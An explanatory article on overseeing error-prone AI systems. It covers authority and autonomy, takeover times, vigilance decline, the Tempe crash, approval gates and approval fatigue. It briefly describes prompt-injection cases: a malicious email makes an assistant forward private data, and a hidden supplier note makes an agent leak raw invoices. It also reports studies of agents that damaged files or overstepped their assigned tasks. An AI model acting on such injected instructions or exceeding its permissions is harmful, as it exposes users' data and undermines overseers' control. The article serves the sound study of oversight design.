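# Supervising error-prone AI systems: human oversight, limits on action and prescribed tasks

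## Error-prone AI systems and the ways to limit them

An error-prone AI system is one whose operators know that it sometimes acts wrongly but cannot predict when. Such systems set chemical doses, steer warehouse robots and send email for office workers. Organisations use them because they are right most of the time and can save a good deal of material and labour. K-water, South Korea's public water corporation, completed a pilot of an AI water treatment plant at Hwaseong in April 2022. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, the plant operates autonomously, where staff used to rely on their own analysis and judgment. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, lists 14% less chemical use and 10% less power use among the results.

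Such savings give operators a reason to tolerate some mistakes, provided that the mistakes do no serious harm. Engineers developed many of the methods for preventing such harm before modern AI, for aviation, nuclear power and undersea vehicles. These methods all assume that the system will go wrong at some moment that nobody predicted.

### Why a useful system fails without warning

A conventional controller follows rules that an engineer wrote and can reread. A learned system gets its behaviour from patterns in example data, and nobody can go through those patterns and list the inputs that it will mishandle. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other agencies, treats this opacity as a risk in its own right, since staff who cannot follow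 how a model reached a decision also struggle to diagnose and correct its errors. (Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical processes, such as those in a water plant.)

Unfamiliar conditions are one common cause of error. A dosing model trained on data from ten ordinary years has little relevant data to draw on when a flood fills the river with mud. Conditions can also change slowly. CISA describes "model drift", in which accuracy falls over time because the incoming data no longer resemble the training data, perhaps because the plant has changed its own process. Faulty sensor data are another cause. Even a model that is working perfectly can calculate the wrong dose if the sensor reading is wrong.

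Language models can also hallucinate, meaning they invent facts, and they can misread instructions, sometimes because an instruction is ambiguous and sometimes because an attacker has hidden a command in a document the model is processing. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a list of security risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, names both hallucination and hidden commands as common triggers of damaging actions. The risk to a plant depends on where the model is used. CISA observes that predictive models typically run close to the equipment and language models in the business offices, so a bad sensor is a greater risk to a dosing model than an invented fact. This division is weaker in robotics, because newer robot models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

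Any of these causes can lead to a silent failure, in which the system keeps running, with high apparent confidence, on a false picture of the world. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review whose author heads a company in the field, defines the term precisely for a machine with a step that decides whether to authorise each proposed action. A silent failure occurs when that step authorises an action that is unacceptable in the true state of the world, or one that the evidence available at the time was too weak to justify. The second condition includes unjustified actions that happen to cause no harm. A robot that drives blind through an aisle and hits nothing has still failed, and an operator who counts only collisions will overestimate how well it works.

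Or works through a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. Its sensing and control take 0.25 seconds to react, its brakes slow it by 1.6 metres per second every second, and the designer wants 0.2 metres to spare. The distance it needs in order to stop is then

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres.

A pallet blocks part of the robot's view, and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clearance, but its outdated map shows the aisle as open. The planner proposes a shortcut. A filter for harmful instructions passes the command because "move to the target pallet" is harmless. The motor controller also accepts the speed because it uses the same map. No component crashes or triggers an alarm.

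The example shows why a model's own confidence is a poor safeguard. The model computes its confidence from the same mistaken picture of the situation that led to the error. Protection therefore has to come from a person with other information, a second sensor, or a limit that applies regardless of the model's output.

### Authority and autonomy

A system's authority is what it is permitted and technically able to do, and its autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding or checking. Either can vary without the other changing, but they are easy to confuse because the systems that people worry about most have plenty of both.

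An AI system's autonomy, or how much it does without human checks, is separate from its authority, or what it is able to do. A model that reads every sensor in a water plant day and night and posts warnings to a screen without review has high autonomy but almost no authority, because it cannot move any valves. A model that can open the main chlorine valve, but only when an operator presses a button for each movement, has large authority and very little autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the same distinction for software, using "agency" for roughly what authority means here. It contrasts an agent that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day with one that has many tools but keeps stopping to consult its user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for the tools, permissions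 and systems within an agent's reach, and defines autonomy separately.

Distinguishing authority from autonomy helps developers choose how to fix a problem. OWASP describes an email assistant that summarises incoming messages. The add-on that connects it to the mailbox can also send mail, so an attacker can use a malicious message to make the assistant forward private information to them. The developer could choose an add-on that only reads mail, log in to the mail service with read-only permission, or require the user to press "send" on every message. The first two changes reduce the assistant's authority but still let it work alone. The third reduces its autonomy without changing its authority.

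Telling the model not to send mail is a much weaker remedy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that role prompts and instructions can steer an agent's behaviour but do not by themselves create enforced limits. Its example is a research agent that is technically able to compose a valid order to a stockbroker. Blocking that order takes a separate control, which a prompt describing the agent as a researcher does not provide.

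Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that the design of the oversight determines whether a person must approve an action, but not whether it can be undone, which depends on the action itself. For example, requiring a person to approve the release of chlorine into water mains does not make it possible to take the chlorine back out.

### In, on and out of the loop

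Three terms describe a person's role in overseeing an AI system. A person is in the loop when the system cannot act until the person does, as when an operator confirms each new dose. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself but the person can intervene, as when the operator watches the doses change and can switch to manual control. A person is out of the loop when, for example, the doses change overnight and nobody is in a position to stop them.

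In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. On their account, people can intervene only if they have the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. Badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. For example, an operator who can see the dosing chart but has no override cannot effectively oversee the system, even if that is their job.

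Engineers had a finer scale long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and this table paraphrases their version.

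| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
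| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own program selects the event |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

The person is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6 and more or less out of the loop from level 8 upwards. Level 7 is a borderline case because someone who hears about an action afterwards can correct only what comes next. Later scales follow the same pattern. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces a line from the undersea scale through the industry levels for driving automation to AI agents. For agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

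But a single number for a whole machine doesn't show which of its functions are automated. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed assigning a level separately to each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. One water plant might automate its measurements and forecasts completely, have the computer suggest a dose (level 4 for deciding) and leave the valve to the operator (level 1 for acting). Another might have staff test the water and choose the dose, then let a computer operate the valve. Both would fall somewhere in the middle of a single scale, but they would fail differently. In the first plant, a faulty sensor would feed both the model and the screen on which the operator checks the model's suggestion, so the operator, despite being in the loop, may approve the wrong dose for the same reason the model suggested it.

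### The water plant: a worked example

The following sections return to one example, a fictional water treatment plant with invented numbers. An AI system there adjusts the chlorine dose every 15 minutes, which comes to 96 adjustments a day and 35,040 a year. Too little chlorine can leave germs alive in the water, and too much can make the water unsafe to drink.

Suppose that 0.5% of the settings are wrong. That gives about 175 wrong settings a year. Most of them are slightly too high or too low and make no difference to anyone. If 2% are serious, the plant can expect about 3.5 serious errors a year. How much harm these do depends on how many get past whatever checks the plant has, and on the damage that each one causes:

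*expected harm = decisions × error rate × share serious × share not caught × damage*

With no checks, the share of serious errors not caught is 1, and the yearly harm is 3.5 times the damage from one serious error. If a check stops four in five, the share not caught falls to 0.2, and about 0.7 serious errors a year reach the water, or one every 17 months.

The miss rate, or share of errors not caught, has to be measured for serious errors in particular. A reviewer who catches nearly every trivial slip but overlooks silent failures will have a good average record without protecting anyone from serious harm. The error rate needs similar care because it is an uncertain estimate from testing, and a yearly average doesn't show when the errors occur. At 96 settings a day, one drifting sensor could produce the whole year's expected 175 wrong settings in less than two days. A supervisor who could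 handle one wrong setting every other day might not cope with that, and people drinking the water might be harmed.

The formula also leaves out the harm that checks can cause. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary downtime, distract operators and lead to further human error. A check that blocked every setting would reduce the expected harm in the formula to zero, but it would leave the town without properly treated water.

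### Five measures, and what each one changes

Under human supervision or approval, a person either watches the system and can take over, or must approve an action before it happens. This lowers the share of errors that go uncaught, and a fast takeover can also reduce the damage by stopping an error early.

Escalation means that the system stops and hands a decision to a person when a case looks too uncertain or falls outside its task. The system then makes fewer decisions alone, and its error rate on those falls if the cases it hands over are the ones it would have got wrong. That condition may well not hold. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of software agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files, found agents that acted on their own but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence.

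Operating limits are fixed bounds on the actions the system may take, the values it may set, or the places and conditions in which it may act. For example, a minimum and maximum chlorine dose reduce the share of errors that are serious and the damage the worst errors can do, although the model remains just as error-prone.

A safety layer is a separate, simpler mechanism that can block, change or replace the system's action. It lowers the share of errors that go uncaught. How much damage remains depends on the fallback, which is what happens instead of the blocked action.

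In a prescribed task, the steps, options and checks are fixed before the system starts. The system has fewer decisions to make and usually gets a smaller share of them wrong, because each is a choice among a few known options.

Because the terms multiply, measures that act on different terms can reinforce one another. If dose limits halve the damage and a check catches 80% of serious errors, the expected harm falls to a tenth of its original level, provided the check works as well on the errors that the limits let through as on the rest.

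Feng and colleagues treat an AI system's authority and autonomy as properties that a developer can set independently. Safin and Balta reply that the two are linked in practice, because a system that acts alone gives people fewer chances to correct its errors and so can be reliable only with less authority. They sketch this trade-off as a set of curves without assuming a formal relationship, but the harm formula supplies a rough one. More autonomy tends to raise the share of errors not caught, and more authority tends to raise the damage. A developer can still choose any combination of the two, but a plant that doubles the share of errors not caught must halve the possible damage to stay as safe as it was.

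## Constant supervision by a person who can take over

The most familiar way to use an error-prone AI system is to keep a person on the loop, like a driver at the wheel of a car that steers itself. While all goes well, the person only watches. When the system makes a mistake, the person has to notice it, understand it, take control and recover. Recovery means braking or steering in a car, and perhaps draining a tank in a water plant.

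Each of those steps takes time, and supervision prevents harm only if their total delay is shorter than the time left before the harm.

### The time a takeover needs

Suppose a car is driving itself at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, when a broken-down van comes into view 100 metres ahead. The software does not recognise the van. The driver takes 1 second to notice it, 1 second to realise that the car is not going to brake, and 0.7 seconds to get a foot onto the pedal. Hard braking then slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. The distance the car covers before it stops is

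20 × 2.7 + 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 54 + 25 = 79 metres,

which leaves 21 metres to spare. Now let the same driver spend the first 2 seconds looking at a phone. The car travels 94 metres before the brakes come on, and it hits the van at about 63 km/h.

A water plant usually has more time. If treated water spends four hours in a storage tank before it reaches anyone, an operator can check the readings once an hour, take half an hour to test a sample by hand and five minutes to switch to manual dosing, and still have almost two and a half hours to correct the problem. This assumes the operator notices the problem at the next check, but noticing could take days if the readings come from the sensor that has failed.

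Researchers have measured the delays most thoroughly in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. It defined takeover time as the interval between an alert or a critical event on the road and the driver's first intervention, which includes noticing, understanding and taking control but not recovery. The average was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), but the averages from individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some of that variation reflects how much warning drivers had. The longest times came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no need to hurry.

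Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the alert was a sound or a vibration. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down, and age had no consistent effect.

An average is a poor basis for a safety margin, though. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers needing far longer than the rest. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are the outliers in the distribution. Nearly all the data in the 129 studies also came from simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants generally know something is going to happen.

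In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and examined 6,206 that occurred while the car was only keeping its lane or following traffic. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, so these drivers were evidently watching the road rather than waiting for an alarm.

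But the danger did not end when the driver took control. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if neither vehicle changed speed, for 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its minimum on average about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. Designers who measure only the time until the driver first touches the pedal will therefore underestimate how long a takeover needs. The data include only takeovers that happened, so they omit cases in which a driver should have intervened but never did.

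### Why people stop noticing

Psychologists knew long before self-driving cars that people are bad at watching for rare events. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, investigated why wartime radar operators missed submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in one-second steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened twelve times every half hour. Although the task was easy and the volunteers were willing, their attention faded. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

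Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who were looking for a signal, a supervisor of an AI system is looking for a failure by something that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested that situation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When it failed to correct one, the participant had to step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, compared with about 33% when it was constant.

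At a miss rate of 67%, the operator of the fictional water plant would miss more than two of its 3.5 serious dosing errors a year. The laboratory figure doesn't transfer directly, because the participants also had two other jobs to do. In a second experiment they had only the gauges to watch, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. The problem seems to be that people dividing their attention give less of it to whatever has been working well, which is sensible until it fails. Drivers may not always do this. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that only some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on.

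The degree of automation also matters. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34). People also had a poorer grasp of what was going on when there was more automation (−0.29). These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. A constantly supervised AI system is always beyond that point, because it acts by itself.

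Individual experiments disagreed, and a few found no loss. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers learn more by studying real control rooms than by extrapolating from laboratory tasks. Their objection is a good reason not to use the −0.34 figure in a safety calculation for a power station, but a weaker reason to expect that the station's operators will be immune to the loss.

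### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better technology might not solve the problem. Designers automate because they regard people as slow and unreliable, but they automate only what they know how to and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain. The hardest of these is to step in when the automation cannot cope.

Operators who seldom control the process by hand lose the skill, yet they have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual. They must also judge whether the computer is deciding correctly, although the company installed it because it could handle more information, faster, than they could. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases the need for training, and that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most, since they get the least practice on the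 job.

Later evidence supports the worry about skill. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' manual skills were mostly still good, but they struggled more with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI system that highlights growths. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

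### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the timing of the crash to a fraction of a second.

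| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Labels her an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Unknown" again, partly in the lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
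| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The sensors worked, and the software detected the woman in time. But each time it relabelled her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it kept treating her as standing still or travelling along the next lane. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave her no signal that the pause had begun. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, and it was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit the woman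 at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. Earlier in the trip, she took control 3 seconds after an alarm signaled that the software was disengaging. She could respond to an alarm, but the fatal error triggered none until a fifth of a second before impact.

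The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the woman and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That is little time, given that takeovers in the simulator studies took 2.72 seconds on average.

Uber had removed other protections. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors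 rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor.

### Tesla's supervised cars in 2026

Uber employed its operators and trained them for at least three weeks, whereas Tesla relies on its customers to supervise. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches the road and remains responsible.

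In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with the software. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to the news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the reports, a car entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. The owner can see a red light as well as the software can, so if the reports are right, both the software and the person supervising it failed in each of those six cases.

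NHTSA opened another investigation in June 2026, after a Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies a driver-assistance system was on, but the driver's statement does not establish what the software was doing.

The overall trend is disputed. Tesla says that cars using the software have far fewer major collisions than human drivers do. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, counts 950 crashes with deployed airbags in Tesla's own reports for January to September 2026, against roughly 350 a year earlier. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles driven. The share of miles driven in cities, where driving is harder, also rose from 36% to 42%, so the software need not have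 become worse. Neither side's figures isolate the supervisor's contribution, because crash counts leave out the errors that the owner caught.

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in 2025 with an employee on board as a safety monitor, and the company has since run some without one. In July 2026 it announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if accurate, that record is statistically compatible with a true rate of one notable incident every 127,000 miles. By October NHTSA was considering a petition alleging that the robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, speed in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

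Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab was in eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened during driverless taxi service at no more than about 8 km/h, according to *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, from the Turkish technology site Webtekno. The presence of a test driver did not prevent the two crashes with reported injuries, which happened in faster trials. Tesla was using test drivers for the riskier driving, so these crashes don't show that having a driver on board makes the cars more dangerous.

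### Keeping the supervisor alert

Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to putting two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and cut the top speed to 25 mph (40 km/h). The NTSB welcomed the changes but had no before-and-after measurements of the operators' attention. Other research gives some idea of the effect each kind of measure can have.

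Attention monitoring can detect when an operator looks away from the road, which is the easiest lapse to see. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber's sporadic video checks caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use, and a camera that checked constantly would presumably have caught more. But cameras measure only where the eyes point, and a person can stare at the road while thinking about something else.

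Two supervisors who share a screen, a boring shift and a belief that the system works tend to miss the same failures. When each supervisor misses 30% of failures, the pair would miss only 9% if their misses were independent, but under these conditions they are not. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka et al., 2000) found that two-person crews in a flight simulator were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation had failed to flag. Giving the two people different jobs or different sources of information should help more than just adding a second person.

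The evidence for shorter shifts is better. When Mackworth's subjects alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their detection rate no longer declined. By that standard, Uber's four-hour limit is much too long to prevent lapses of attention, although drivers have more to look at than Mackworth's subjects, who watched a blank clock face.

Managers can also insert test faults so that operators encounter faults more often. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for target objects, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A plant could occasionally display a false chlorine reading and record whether the operator reacts, which would also let it measure the miss rate. The test must not change the real dose, and the operator must be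 able to find out quickly that it was a test, because otherwise it could hide a real fault.

Practising manual control helps with both attention and skill. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave an automated monitoring task back to participants for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and they were better at spotting the automation's failures afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also found that one earlier takeover speeds up the next. For the water plant, this might mean an hour of manual dosing each week. Given Casner and colleagues' findings on pilots, the hour should include diagnosing a misleading instrument as well as turning the valve.

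### What trained supervisors have prevented

Accident reports make supervision look worse than it is, because they describe only the times it failed. Counting the times it succeeded requires working out what the machine would have done if nobody had intervened.

Waymo, Google's sister company, used trained operators to supervise its test cars in Arizona. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving under this supervision. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo could simulate what the software would have done and how other road users would probably have responded. The company counted 47 collisions or minor contacts. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 happened only in simulation, because the operator had prevented them. On these figures, the operators prevented about three in five of the contacts that would otherwise have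 occurred. They could not have prevented many of the other 18, such as those in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car. The simulations were Waymo's own and depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted, but they remain the most direct evidence that supervision works.

Professional test drivers are also quick. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' test vehicles, less than half the average from the simulator studies. A driver who responded that fast would have taken over within the 2 to 4 seconds available in Tempe. Uber's record before the crash was not alarming. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 33 of those another vehicle hit the Uber car. In one of the other four, an operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle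 and hit a parked car, and hitting the oncoming vehicle would probably have been worse.

Unlike many supervisors, these drivers could see the road for themselves, so errors in the car's sensors did not affect their view. An operator in a control room sees little except sensor readings. In the water plant, scheduled tests with a hand-held chlorine tester would give the operator a similar, though more limited, independent check.

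## Human approval before an action is carried out

An approval gate holds an action until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. A reviewer who looks away therefore delays the work, whereas without the gate a moment's inattention could let an error through. This advantage disappears if the reviewer approves actions without reading them, and experiments with AI agents suggest that people often do.

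### How a gate works

Suppose the water plant's model proposes at 14:00 to raise the chlorine dose from 1.8 to 2.6 milligrams per litre. The control software holds the proposal and shows it on the operator's screen, with whatever supporting information the designer chose to include. The operator can approve or refuse it until 14:15, when the next proposal arrives.

If the operator refuses, the dose stays at 1.8 and the model can propose something else. The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If silence counts as consent, the operator has only a veto (level 6 on the ten-level scale), and any change the model proposes while the operator is away repairing a pump goes ahead. If the system treats silence as refusal, the plant keeps the old dose, which is safe only while the river stays the same. The old dose may be dangerous after a flood, so the plant also needs a safe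 fallback and a second person to call.

The gate must release exactly the action that the reviewer approved. If the model recalculates and proposes 3.4 milligrams instead, the earlier approval should lapse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the details on the screen come from a separate recorder, not from the AI system's description. It also recommends that the software check those details again if anything changes after the review.

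If an operator must approve each of the 35,040 yearly dose settings before it is applied, the operator's miss rate determines how many of the 3.5 serious errors reach the water.

| Miss rate | Serious errors that reach the water each year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | Almost 3 years |
| 50% | 1.75 | 7 months |
| 86% | 3.0 | 4 months |

Only one proposal in 10,000 is seriously wrong. If the reviewer misses 86% of these, requiring approval prevents about one serious error every two years. At 30 seconds per proposal, reviewing takes 48 minutes a day, or nearly 600 hours for every serious error prevented. Reviewers therefore have to keep the same watch for rare events that wears out supervisors.

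### Approval fatigue

The 86% comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes programs by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Users traditionally had to approve its riskier actions one by one. For the experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding sessions in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

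Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while an automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer did equally well throughout. This decline in attention as requests pile up is usually called approval fatigue, but part of the drop could arise because testers who approve everything quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner.

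Adding human review after the automated reviewer would have made almost no difference. The automated reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have missed 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the automated reviewer alone.

Anthropic also found that users in ordinary work reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Most requests are harmless, so the 3% does not prove that users are careless. A perfect reviewer at the water plant would reject only 0.5% of the doses. The 39% does not measure how well people spot danger either, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different one. But it suggests that people read a plan and argue with it, which they seldom do with a single command.

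Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to a plant. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making automated review the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a destroyed file would not have harmed them. A control-room operator is trained, is responsible for the result and can check other instruments. But a wrong dose is harder to spot than the obviously dangerous commands the testers faced, because it looks much like a right one. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude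 Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constantly clicking to approve commands, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous ones through.

People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. A miss rate of about 40% is still rather high, given that the session was short, the descriptions were in plain language, and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal.

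Yan's other two groups received fewer requests but did no better. An automated reviewer sent one group only ten actions, including all seven bad ones, and the group blocked 54% of the bad ones. The other group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, received about 11 requests each and blocked only 40% of the bad actions. Some of this group joined after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Still, cutting requests from 18 to about 10 evidently did not make people read the rest more carefully.

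### What the reviewer sees

Some dangerous approval requests look harmless even to a reviewer who reads them. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

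Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked each of them to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
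| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of linking them is less certain, since the data are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Linking made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where each of the fuller screens led to 7 wrong approvals out of 30.

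Better information takes longer to read. At 33 seconds per proposal, the water plant's operator would spend 53 minutes a day approving 96 proposals, compared with 26 minutes using the short description. This gives the operator a strong incentive to skip the extra material.

### Automation bias

Someone who studies every detail can still approve a wrong action because the suggestion sways their judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since run many of the controlled experiments in medicine.

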